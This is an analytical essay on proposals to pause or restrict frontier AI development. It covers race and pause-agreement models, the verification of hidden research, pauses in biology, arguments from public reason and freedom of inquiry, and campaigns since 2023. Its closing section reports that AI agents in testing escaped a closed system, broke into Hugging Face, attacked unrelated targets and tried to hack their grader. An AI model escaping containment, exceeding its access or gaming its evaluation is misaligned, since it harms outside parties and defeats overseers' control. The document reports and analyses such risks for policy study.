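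Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest can favour restraint. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses causes none. Each state's best choice depends on *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology.

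| Value of *C* | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race. |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses, even if the other races. |

A government that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause, whatever its rival does. But in this model a state that pauses can still win, with an 18% chance even against an evenly matched rival that is racing. If that chance were zero, racing against such a rival would be better than pausing by 0.425 of the value of a safe win, however large *C* was, which is Tan's result again. Fear of catastrophe gives a state a reason to pause only if pausing makes the catastrophe less likely.

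Tan suggests changing the payoffs by requiring companies to deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. To stop all socially harmful deployment, the deposit would have to be twice what a catastrophe would cost one player, which Tan admits nobody could pay. Smaller deposits would still help. Another option is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits, but in the example above that share would have to be about 49.5%.

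Inspections could also reduce the pressure to race by showing each side that the other was still far from AGI. But if they showed that one country was about to finish, its rival might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### How long an agreement could last

In *AI 2040*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan includes a five-year pause in frontier development starting in 2035. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) examines how long two rivals would keep to such a pause.

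The model covers a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. In the model, using powerful systems carries some risk of catastrophe each month, and building stronger ones adds further risk. Safety research reduces both risks. During a pause, the risk from building stronger systems disappears while safety research continues.

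In a scenario where one country is six months behind another, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

Gan calculates the following probabilities of a global catastrophe.

| | 18-month takeoff (baseline) | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
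| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The length of the baseline takeoff, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time all come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. So does the assumption that a single country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research to match the group's view that strict regulation would reduce that chance to about 40%. The model's results can't be evidence that safety research works, because that assumption is built into the model.

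Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other country's AI. If the other country goes on to complete its own takeoff, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 6.7%.

The risk also depends heavily on how countries use the time. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and moves the computing power it was using for capability research into safety, the risk is 29%. If it instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, the risk is 71%.

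The low figures for mutual pauses also require both countries to comply. To see whether they would, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its research and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%.

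If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months to detect cheating.

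In the model, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more computing power, so it needs less time to catch up: 8.6 months after a year of pausing, and 5.7 after two years. In month 18.9 the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on the burden of deterring cheating outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

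In Gan's main example, a 36-month pause, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 18.9, about halfway through. A 24-month pause might avoid this problem, because only about five months would remain at that point, too few for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarted. The 36-month agreement could last until month 25.5 if both countries did the same amount of safety research and could verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent any agreement. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries could not make an agreement even at the original monitoring cost. Limiting the number of new chips would help, because the time available to inspectors shrinks only as computing power grows.

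These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on milder risks than those in the scenario itself. With the scenario's own risks, the agreement is worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart its research even if it caught the follower cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter the follower. If full-speed development had only a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agreement would end almost immediately, because the countries would gain less from it.

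### Restricting research itself

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would control chips as well as training. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 that year, would have to be in monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

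The draft restricts research on algorithms because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years developers could use 10<sup>22</sup> operations, few enough to need no approval, to match a model trained at the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Eventually an ordinary home computer might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

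Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, according to one estimate. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing power.

Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include many years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They accept that a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk, but think it might not be enough.

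Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty completely. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. However, companies that expected the limits to end on a fixed date would spend the time preparing to race.

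Scher and colleagues reject the objection that governments should wait until the danger is clearer. They reply that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that once one exists, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They wanted development to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. AI now does a growing share of that research, so any agreement may already need the more intrusive controls on use.

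Others would rather build defences and adapt, as people have done with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues expect that for at least one new technology, perhaps a biological weapon, attack will be much cheaper than defence. Even where defence eventually has the advantage, attackers may strike before defences are ready.

A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest limits on that power, and argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. People who doubt that superintelligence is near will find this argument less convincing, since the surveillance would begin immediately. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement, and therefore propose introducing it in stages.

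### Finding hidden research

Large training runs are relatively easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan in *AI 2040* relies on about 99% of AI-relevant computing power being in large data centres that countries could declare to each other.

Research on algorithms is much harder to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

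However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more computing power to test them. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and he guesses informally that criminalising the research would cut it to 1% to 10% of its previous level. As AI takes over more of the work, tracking those people will become less useful, because a copy of an AI system is easier to hide than a scientist.

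Scher lists 28 possible verification methods. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum for their families. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American inspectors have at nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to be sure nobody had tampered with the system.

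Countries might also deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while, but sabotaging data centres wouldn't stop better algorithms from spreading. If cyberattacks stopped working, countries might threaten missile strikes instead, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war.

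### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory. The pause lasted about seven months, until roughly 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

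There is no well-known case of a scientist breaking the pause. The American rules that followed in 1976 were less successful. A team in San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved it. The pause produced a way to manage the risk but little evidence about how large the risk was. That evidence came from later research, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years.

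The second pause was narrower and lasted longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to continue.

The government used the time to commission a study of the risks and benefits and consult a panel of experts. It ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new system for reviewing proposals. People learned more about how to judge such experiments, though they still disagreed about whether the benefits justified the risks.

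The pause didn't apply to laboratories with private or foreign funding, so they could continue without violating it. Its scope was also disputed. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant supporting work on hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, and critics later attacked that decision.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui clearly defied calls to halt heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that children can pass on. Several groups of scientists called for restraint in 2015. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

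In 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a formal moratorium on creating gene-edited children and suggested that it might last five years. In 2025, three organisations in cell and gene therapy asked for ten. Meanwhile, research continued on embryos that nobody intended to implant, in countries where the law allowed it. In 2020, one team found that trying to repair a gene could make an embryo lose much or all of a chromosome. Scientists discovered this danger because they had continued the research after they stopped creating edited children.

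That distinction is harder to apply to AI because a sufficiently capable AGI, unlike an edited embryo in a dish, might escape and harm people while researchers were still studying it. Nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that, like the weakened bacteria, could not survive outside the laboratory.

The incentives also differ. The scientists who called for the pause in 1974 worked mainly at universities and had no products to withdraw from sale, whereas AI companies have customers, investors and rivals. The American government could pause gain-of-function research by withholding grants, but private money pays for most frontier AI research. And no government thought edited babies would let it dominate the world, so China had little reason to protect He Jiankui.

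Breaking an AI pause could also do far more harm. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, but a single laboratory that secretly built a dangerous AGI might endanger everyone. An AI pause would therefore need much better compliance than any of the three precedents needed.

AI is easier to control than embryo editing in one respect. Training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre that is difficult to hide, whereas many biology laboratories have the equipment to edit an embryo. The advantage for AI will shrink as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

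## When moral and religious convictions may limit research by law

Scientists who disagreed with Berg and his colleagues in 1974 could continue their experiments, but a legal ban on AGI research would remove that choice. It might stop an atheist's work because of what Christians believe about the soul, or delay a patient's cure because of what a philosopher believes about machine suffering. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether supporters of such a law owe the atheist and the patient reasons they could accept.

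### Refusing and forbidding

Anyone may believe that AGI research is wrong and try to persuade others, and people are usually free to act on that belief themselves. An engineer can turn down a job at an AI company, and an investor can sell her shares. They don't have to prove to the company that they are right, because it isn't entitled to their work or money. If enough people with rare skills refused to work on AGI, they could slow the research considerably without coercing anyone.

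Refusing to work on AGI is harder for someone who already has a contract. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 permits some embryo research but frees conscientious objectors from any duty to take part, though they may have to prove in court that they hold the objection. A similar rule could protect an engineer at a cloud-computing firm who didn't want to help train an AGI, but it would be little use at a company that does nothing but train AGI. A pension fund manager who won't buy AI shares is in a different position, because she is following her conscience with other people's savings.

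A ban also stops people who see nothing wrong with the research. The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984), by a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, described what the law permits as "the minimum requirement for a tolerable society" and accepted that individuals and communities could hold themselves to stricter standards. By that reasoning, a church could tell its members not to work on AGI without asking Parliament to stop everyone else.

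### Public reason

Citizens of a free country will always disagree about religion and about what makes a life good, but they still have to make laws that bind one another. Rawls (1997) argued in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that they should therefore offer one another public reasons on fundamental questions. In his view, people who propose a law must sincerely think their reasons are sufficient, and must reasonably think that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept them.

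Supporters of a law must give reasons that they can reasonably expect other citizens to accept, not just understand. The theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but Calvin could not reasonably expect him to accept his reasons.

The requirement is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, and to voters when they consider which laws they would pass if they were legislators. It doesn't apply to churches, universities or the press, so Pope Leo's encyclical doesn't violate it. Rawls also considered it a moral duty, not a legal one, because enforcing it would violate freedom of speech.

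Rawls allows even a legislator to give religious reasons, provided that sufficient public reasons follow "in due course". He thought the campaigners against slavery met this condition, even when their speeches were religious, because their conclusions supported basic constitutional values. A senator could likewise quote the encyclical in a debate on AI and then explain, in terms an atheist could accept, why hospitals should adopt AI more slowly.

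Rawls meant the requirement of public reason to apply only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. It doesn't cover a rule about fire exits in data centres. It probably covers a ban on a whole branch of research, because the ban restricts an important freedom. It probably also covers a decision to let companies build something that might kill everyone.

### Whether this is fair to believers

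In *Rights and Wrongs, an Interview with Nicholas Wolterstorff* (2008), the Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff defended the right of believers to decide political questions on religious grounds and to say so in public. He denied that principles everyone accepts, or would accept if they reasoned well, could settle basic political issues. If he is right, citizens don't have the shared premises that public reason requires them to argue from.

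Habermas's *Religion in the Public Sphere* quotes Wolterstorff as writing that many religious people believe they ought to base their decisions about fundamental justice on their faith, and "do not view it as an option". Asking them to find other reasons means asking them to set aside what they take to be a duty to God. An atheist who opposes AGI because it may kill people does not have to set aside any such duty.

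Another difficulty is that some people reject even basic freedoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* gives the example of Sayyid Qutb, an Islamist thinker who rejected the right to religious freedom. If every law had to be justified to everyone it binds, a law protecting religious freedom would fail because Qutb rejected that freedom. Rawls avoids this by requiring that laws be justifiable only to reasonable citizens, who are willing to offer others fair terms. His critics can reply that this leaves out the people who most need persuading.

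Wolterstorff wants citizens to ask what justice and the common good require, and he thinks natural rights limit what any government may do, even one with majority support. Other critics who broadly share his position say that believers should look for reasons their secular neighbours could accept, but may still vote for a law if they find none. On this view a religious majority could ban AGI research, as long as it had listened to its opponents and violated nobody's rights.

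The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas takes a position between the two. He agrees with Wolterstorff that ordinary citizens may argue in purely religious language, but he thinks only secular reasons should count inside parliaments, courts and ministries. He would even let the president of a parliament strike religious justifications from the minutes. Without this restriction, he argues, majority rule becomes repression, because the losing side never hears a justification it can judge by its own standards.

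Habermas also thinks a secular society may lose something if it stops listening to believers, because religious traditions can express moral intuitions that other people have forgotten or never put into words. So he wants religious and secular citizens to work together to translate religious claims into terms everyone can assess. Elsewhere he gives the example of the belief that God made humans in his image, which became the secular idea that all people have equal dignity.

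Translating a religious claim into secular terms can change which restrictions it supports. "Only God may make minds" might become "nobody should manufacture a mind in order to own it and sell its work". The second claim would allow a laboratory to make a mind and set it free, but the first would not. A believer who objects to making any mind may feel that the translators kept only the part they already agreed with.

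### Three claims

Suppose a legislator says that machines cannot have souls. This gives no reason to slow research, but she might use it to justify a law that no machine can ever be a person, or that developers need not worry about whether their systems suffer. For Rawls, the claim cannot justify such a law because it depends on a religious doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject. The same objection applies to the opposite claim, that some machines will have souls, and it holds whichever claim is true.

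Habermas would try to translate the religious objection into secular terms. One possible translation is that people should remain responsible for what their machines do, which was part of Leo's concern, and a parliament could base a liability law on that. This would leave open the question of suffering, which legislators could approach as they do with animals, using the widely shared objection to cruelty and whatever evidence scientists had about consciousness. Wolterstorff would let the legislator vote according to her belief about souls if she honestly thought justice required it.

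The claim that no one may risk everyone's life is a much better basis for legal limits on research, because nobody needs a particular religion or philosophy to want to stay alive. Rawls's idea of public reason also allows appeals to evidence that everyone can examine. Disagreement about the size of the risk from AGI doesn't rule out regulation, since legislatures regulate pesticides even though people disagree about their risks.

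A reason that passes the test is admissible but not necessarily decisive. A patient who wants AGI to find a cure also has a public reason, and so does a government that fears a careless rival. If citizens weigh these reasons differently and then vote, Rawls thinks the result binds the losing side.

The claim that a few firms should not decide for everyone fits Rawls's theory best of the three. He distinguishes moral autonomy, a way of living in which people critically examine their deepest aims, from political autonomy, which includes sharing equally in political power. Some religious citizens reject moral autonomy as an ideal, so it can't justify laws, but political autonomy is part of democracy. If companies made a decision that could end or transform everyone's life, citizens would not be sharing equally in power. That is a reason to give the public control over the decision, but not to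 impose a ban if the public would rather go ahead.

### Secular creeds

Some people believe that humanity ought to create its successors. Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and welcomed the prospect that they would take over from biological humans. People can hold this belief without believing in God, but it is still a view about the purpose of human existence, and most people don't share it.

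The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common position that citizens need a plausible secular reason for any coercive law, though that reason may come from a contested philosophy such as utilitarianism. Believers can fairly complain that it seems arbitrary to exclude the claim that only God may make minds while admitting the claim that the universe needs better ones.

Rawls excludes secular doctrines about the whole of life as grounds for law, just as he excludes religious ones, so a government could not tax people to build their successors on the ground that evolution demands it. He also writes that the idea of a future time when society will be "disbanded" is foreign to political society, which citizens are meant to maintain from one generation to the next. Someone like Moravec might reply that machines would be the next generation. But in Rawls's account people enter society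 by birth and leave it by death, and existing citizens have never agreed to hand it over to anyone else.

People who hold this creed may publish it and spend their own money on research that endangers nobody. They need public reasons only once their work puts other people's lives at risk, because until then they are not forcing anything on anyone. The hope of curing disease would count as a public reason, and many of them share it.

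The same standard creates a problem for some advocates of delay. A law that postponed AGI by a century for the sake of trillions of people who might one day exist would rest on the impersonal view, a disputed theory in ethics. Its supporters could appeal instead to ordinary concern for posterity, which Rawls counts as a political value. That would justify protecting future generations, though probably not by imposing unlimited sacrifices on people now alive.

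### Freedom of inquiry

Any limit on research also has to answer the case for letting people investigate what they like. John Stuart Mill made the classic version in *On Liberty* (1859):

1. An opinion that people suppress may be true, and nobody is infallible enough to be sure it isn't.
2. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth.
3. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to defend the true opinion against it will forget why they believe it.
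4. Therefore society should not silence opinions, however few people hold them.

Mill thought freedom of opinion had limits. A newspaper may say that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may stop someone from saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He held that power may be used over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and he didn't count offence as harm. He thought it would be wrong for a country's Muslim majority to ban everyone from eating pork, even though the majority's disgust was real. A ban on AGI based only on the feeling that it insults God would be wrong for the same reason.

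The philosopher Philip Kitcher used Mill's reasoning to argue against some research in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He thought Mill valued free discussion because it helps people to pursue their own good in their own way. If an inquiry is likely to take that ability away from some people, Mill's reason for protecting it does not apply. Kitcher's main example is research into whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less able. He argued that people inclined to prejudice will overrate any evidence that it is, and that if others come to believe the group is less able, they will withdraw support from it. He thought a finding of equality would bring the group little benefit. Kitcher concluded that scientists may have a duty not to do such research.

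He did not conclude that governments should ban it. A ban would let the researchers present themselves as victims, and many people would assume that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth.

The danger from AGI comes mainly from the system that researchers build, whereas in Kitcher's example the harm comes from what people believe after the research. A legal limit on AGI research is therefore easier to justify, because a government can restrict the system without suppressing any opinion about it. Extinction would also end everybody's pursuit of their own good, so research that seriously risked it would fail Kitcher's test by a wide margin. Research with a tiny risk and large expected benefits would pass.

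A company that trains a frontier model is engaged in both research and industrial activity. It learns things nobody knew, such as whether a larger model can plan further ahead, and it uses a factory-sized data center to make a product for sale. Freedom of inquiry protects the company's right to ask such questions and publish the answers, but it has never included a right to use any means of answering them. Chemists, for example, may study how nerve agents work but need permission to make them.

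One way to check whether a law targets knowledge is to ask whether it would still apply if the company learned nothing from the activity. A limit on computing power would, since it treats a scientific experiment and a routine commercial training run alike. It needs the same kind of justification as safety rules in other dangerous industries. The restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose on research into better algorithms are aimed at the knowledge itself. They might stop a mathematician from working out an idea on paper and sharing it, which is close to what Mill most wanted to protect. These restrictions would be justified only if the danger were much greater or much better established.

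### The 14-day rule

Embryo research put the British government in a similar position. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and the technique made embryos outside the body available to scientists. Some people thought an embryo had the same right to life as a child, while others thought it was a collection of cells. The government set up Warnock's committee in 1982 to recommend what the law should permit.

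The committee declined to say when an embryo becomes a person. It thought this seemingly factual question also involved moral judgement, so it asked directly how people ought to treat embryos. Most members concluded that an embryo deserved some legal protection, though less than a child, and that scientists could use it for research if they had a licence and no other way to get the results.

The committee then wanted a precise time limit "in order to allay public anxiety", though it admitted that development is continuous and that there is no single biological stage at which research should stop. Those who cared only about pain could have accepted 22 or 23 days, when the neural tube begins to close, perhaps minus a few days for safety. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days and the British Medical Association 14.

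The committee chose 14 days because a band of cells called the primitive streak appears at about day 15. An embryo can form two streaks and become identical twins, but it can no longer split after this stage, so the committee took the streak as the beginning of an individual's development. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983. According to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, the 14-day limit came from a 1979 American government report, though the United States never made it law.

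Seven of the sixteen members dissented on research, three because they opposed all research on embryos and four because they opposed creating embryos for it. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* calls twinning an odd basis for such an important rule, since no embryo in a research laboratory will ever become an individual. This criticism of the biology is fair, but a limit can be useful without marking a natural boundary, as a speed limit is. People who disagreed about the soul could still agree on whether fourteen days had passed.

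Parliament put the 14-day rule into the 1990 Act, and many other countries adopted some version of it. For about 25 years it hardly slowed research, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for 14 days. BioNews' *The 14 day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* describes how researchers then grew embryos for 13 days and some commentators began to question the limit. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) found a strong case for extending it to at most 30 days, under strict conditions.

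The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reports in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* that the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge called the law extremely valuable for responsible research, but said the limit prevents scientists from fully understanding how organs form. Scientists have almost nothing to study between days 14 and 28, after which they can use donated tissue from miscarriages and abortions. The review consulted 110 members of the public, who were less willing to support a limit of 56 days. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut accepted that longer experiments would probably produce many discoveries, but denied that this justifies removing an ethical boundary. It is hard to measure how much knowledge has been lost because of the rule, since the experiments never took place.

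Like the 14-day rule, a cap on computing power would be simple, checkable and somewhat arbitrary. However, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose is below what companies already use, so it would restrict their work from the first day. People had a quarter of a century to get used to the British rule before many scientists had a reason to want it changed.

### The American funding limits

The United States handled a related dispute by controlling public funding. Embryonic stem cells can turn into any kind of tissue, which makes them promising for medicine, but obtaining them normally destroys an embryo. In 1995, Congress banned federal funding for research on embryos outside the womb. Christianity Today's *Stem Cells* explains that the Clinton administration got around the ban by funding work on cells that others had extracted.

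On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a narrower policy that limited federally funded stem-cell research to existing lines. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put their number at more than 60. Private laboratories could continue as before. In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* (2001), Bush called human life "a sacred gift from our Creator", and the White House said that taxpayers should not encourage the destruction of more embryos.

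The policy was therefore closer to a refusal than to a ban, although Bush was also refusing on behalf of taxpayers who disagreed with him. A defender could give the public reason that citizens should not have to pay for what they regard as killing. But pacifists have to pay for armies, so the defender would need to explain why embryos are different.

The limits were a considerable nuisance for scientists. Anyone working on newer cell lines needed private money and often a separate laboratory, with its own staff and equipment. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, the neuroscientist Fred Gage said he was limiting his effort in the field.

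Researchers disagree about how much the policy slowed the science. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared later papers that cited the early breakthroughs with papers in RNA interference, another new field that the policy didn't affect. American output fell 35–40% below the level they would have expected, with most of the decline between 2001 and 2003. Elite universities, which could find other money, and Americans who worked with foreign partners accounted for most of the recovery.

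Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as for papers on RNA interference.

The teams disagree partly because they measured different things. The field produced only 42 papers in the five years after the first major study in 1998, so even a large early fall would barely show in a total for the whole decade. The comparison of shares may also hide a loss, because Americans isolated the cells first and, without the limits, might have done better in this field than in others. The total also includes work that state governments funded, partly in response to the federal policy. States provided $250 million in 2007 alone.

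Both teams found that the work moved. California came to produce 30% of American papers in the field, and output fell in states that offered no funding. Almost 30% of the American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. Vakili and colleagues also cite a study by Moon and Cho, which found that American scientists did relatively less work on creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted, while scientists in permissive countries did more.

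Stricter rules had a clearer effect on scientists in the countries that imposed them. Ten such countries, including Germany, Japan and France, contributed to 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells over the same period. A German who wanted her country to take no part in destroying embryos could be fairly satisfied with that, but one who wanted fewer embryos destroyed anywhere would also have to count those that scientists used in Britain, Israel and Singapore.

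## How objections have affected frontier AI research since 2023

In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a request for a six-month pause, but no company paused. In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice, for about two weeks at most, and shelved a new model. Many more people objected to AI by then, but OpenAI acted mainly because of what its own models had done. It is much harder to tell whether objections have slowed AI's progress.

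### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause that every major developer joined and that outsiders could verify. If companies didn't arrange one quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and six months was a short time to work out how a company could meet it.

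Some of the signatories' reasons were moral. They asked whether people should automate all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether anyone should develop minds that might eventually replace humans. They didn't think unelected tech leaders should decide these questions. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they added computing power, and said that point had come. They could cite little dangerous behaviour by AI, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people much or carry out serious cyberattacks.

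Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. Philosophers also signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The total eventually reached 31,810. But signing was not binding, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after the launch.

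Some of the letter's harshest critics also wanted governments to regulate AI companies. The institute had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days of the letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on AI-generated media. But they thought the institute was frightening people about imaginary digital minds and overlooking what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They also thought that talk of powerful minds makes it easier to blame a machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

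Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They argued that companies choose what to build as well as how fast to build it. Events since then have made it much harder to call the danger of advanced AI imaginary. Their argument that companies are responsible for their products has held up better, and Pope Leo made a similar one in 2026 when he warned against giving machines legal personhood. A government can act on both concerns by making companies disclose their training data and limiting the models they train.

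A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) reported for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He could point instead to some new government measures. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. None of these measures made a company stop training a model. The letter may have helped bring them about, but the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before the letter.

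### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's next major campaign, launched on 22 October 2025, attracted a broader group (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Signatories included Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser. They called for a prohibition on superintelligence with no set time limit, to last until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures by November, and the institute has since counted 134,015.

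The Future of Life Institute also publicised the support of two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and of Paolo Benanti, who has advised the papacy on AI. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". His objection may not have been intrinsic, because he was talking about machines that nobody knows how to control, and he wanted people to rapidly develop powerful AI tools for curing diseases. Kim similarly opposed a rush to build machines that people can't control.

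Neither of them argued in these statements that only God may make a mind, and the reasons they gave fit the statement's two conditions.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This may explain why so many people with different politics signed. They could support it whether they expected scientists to solve the safety problem in five years or never. By December 2026 no government had imposed the prohibition.

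### The warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people who feared losing control of AI got a concrete example. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that during testing at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) escaped from a closed system, got online and broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and share code. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

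People inside the industry had already begun to call for a slower pace, as Anthropic did in early June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month, Amodei wrote that AI models had gone in four years from hardly producing a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the big AI companies. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

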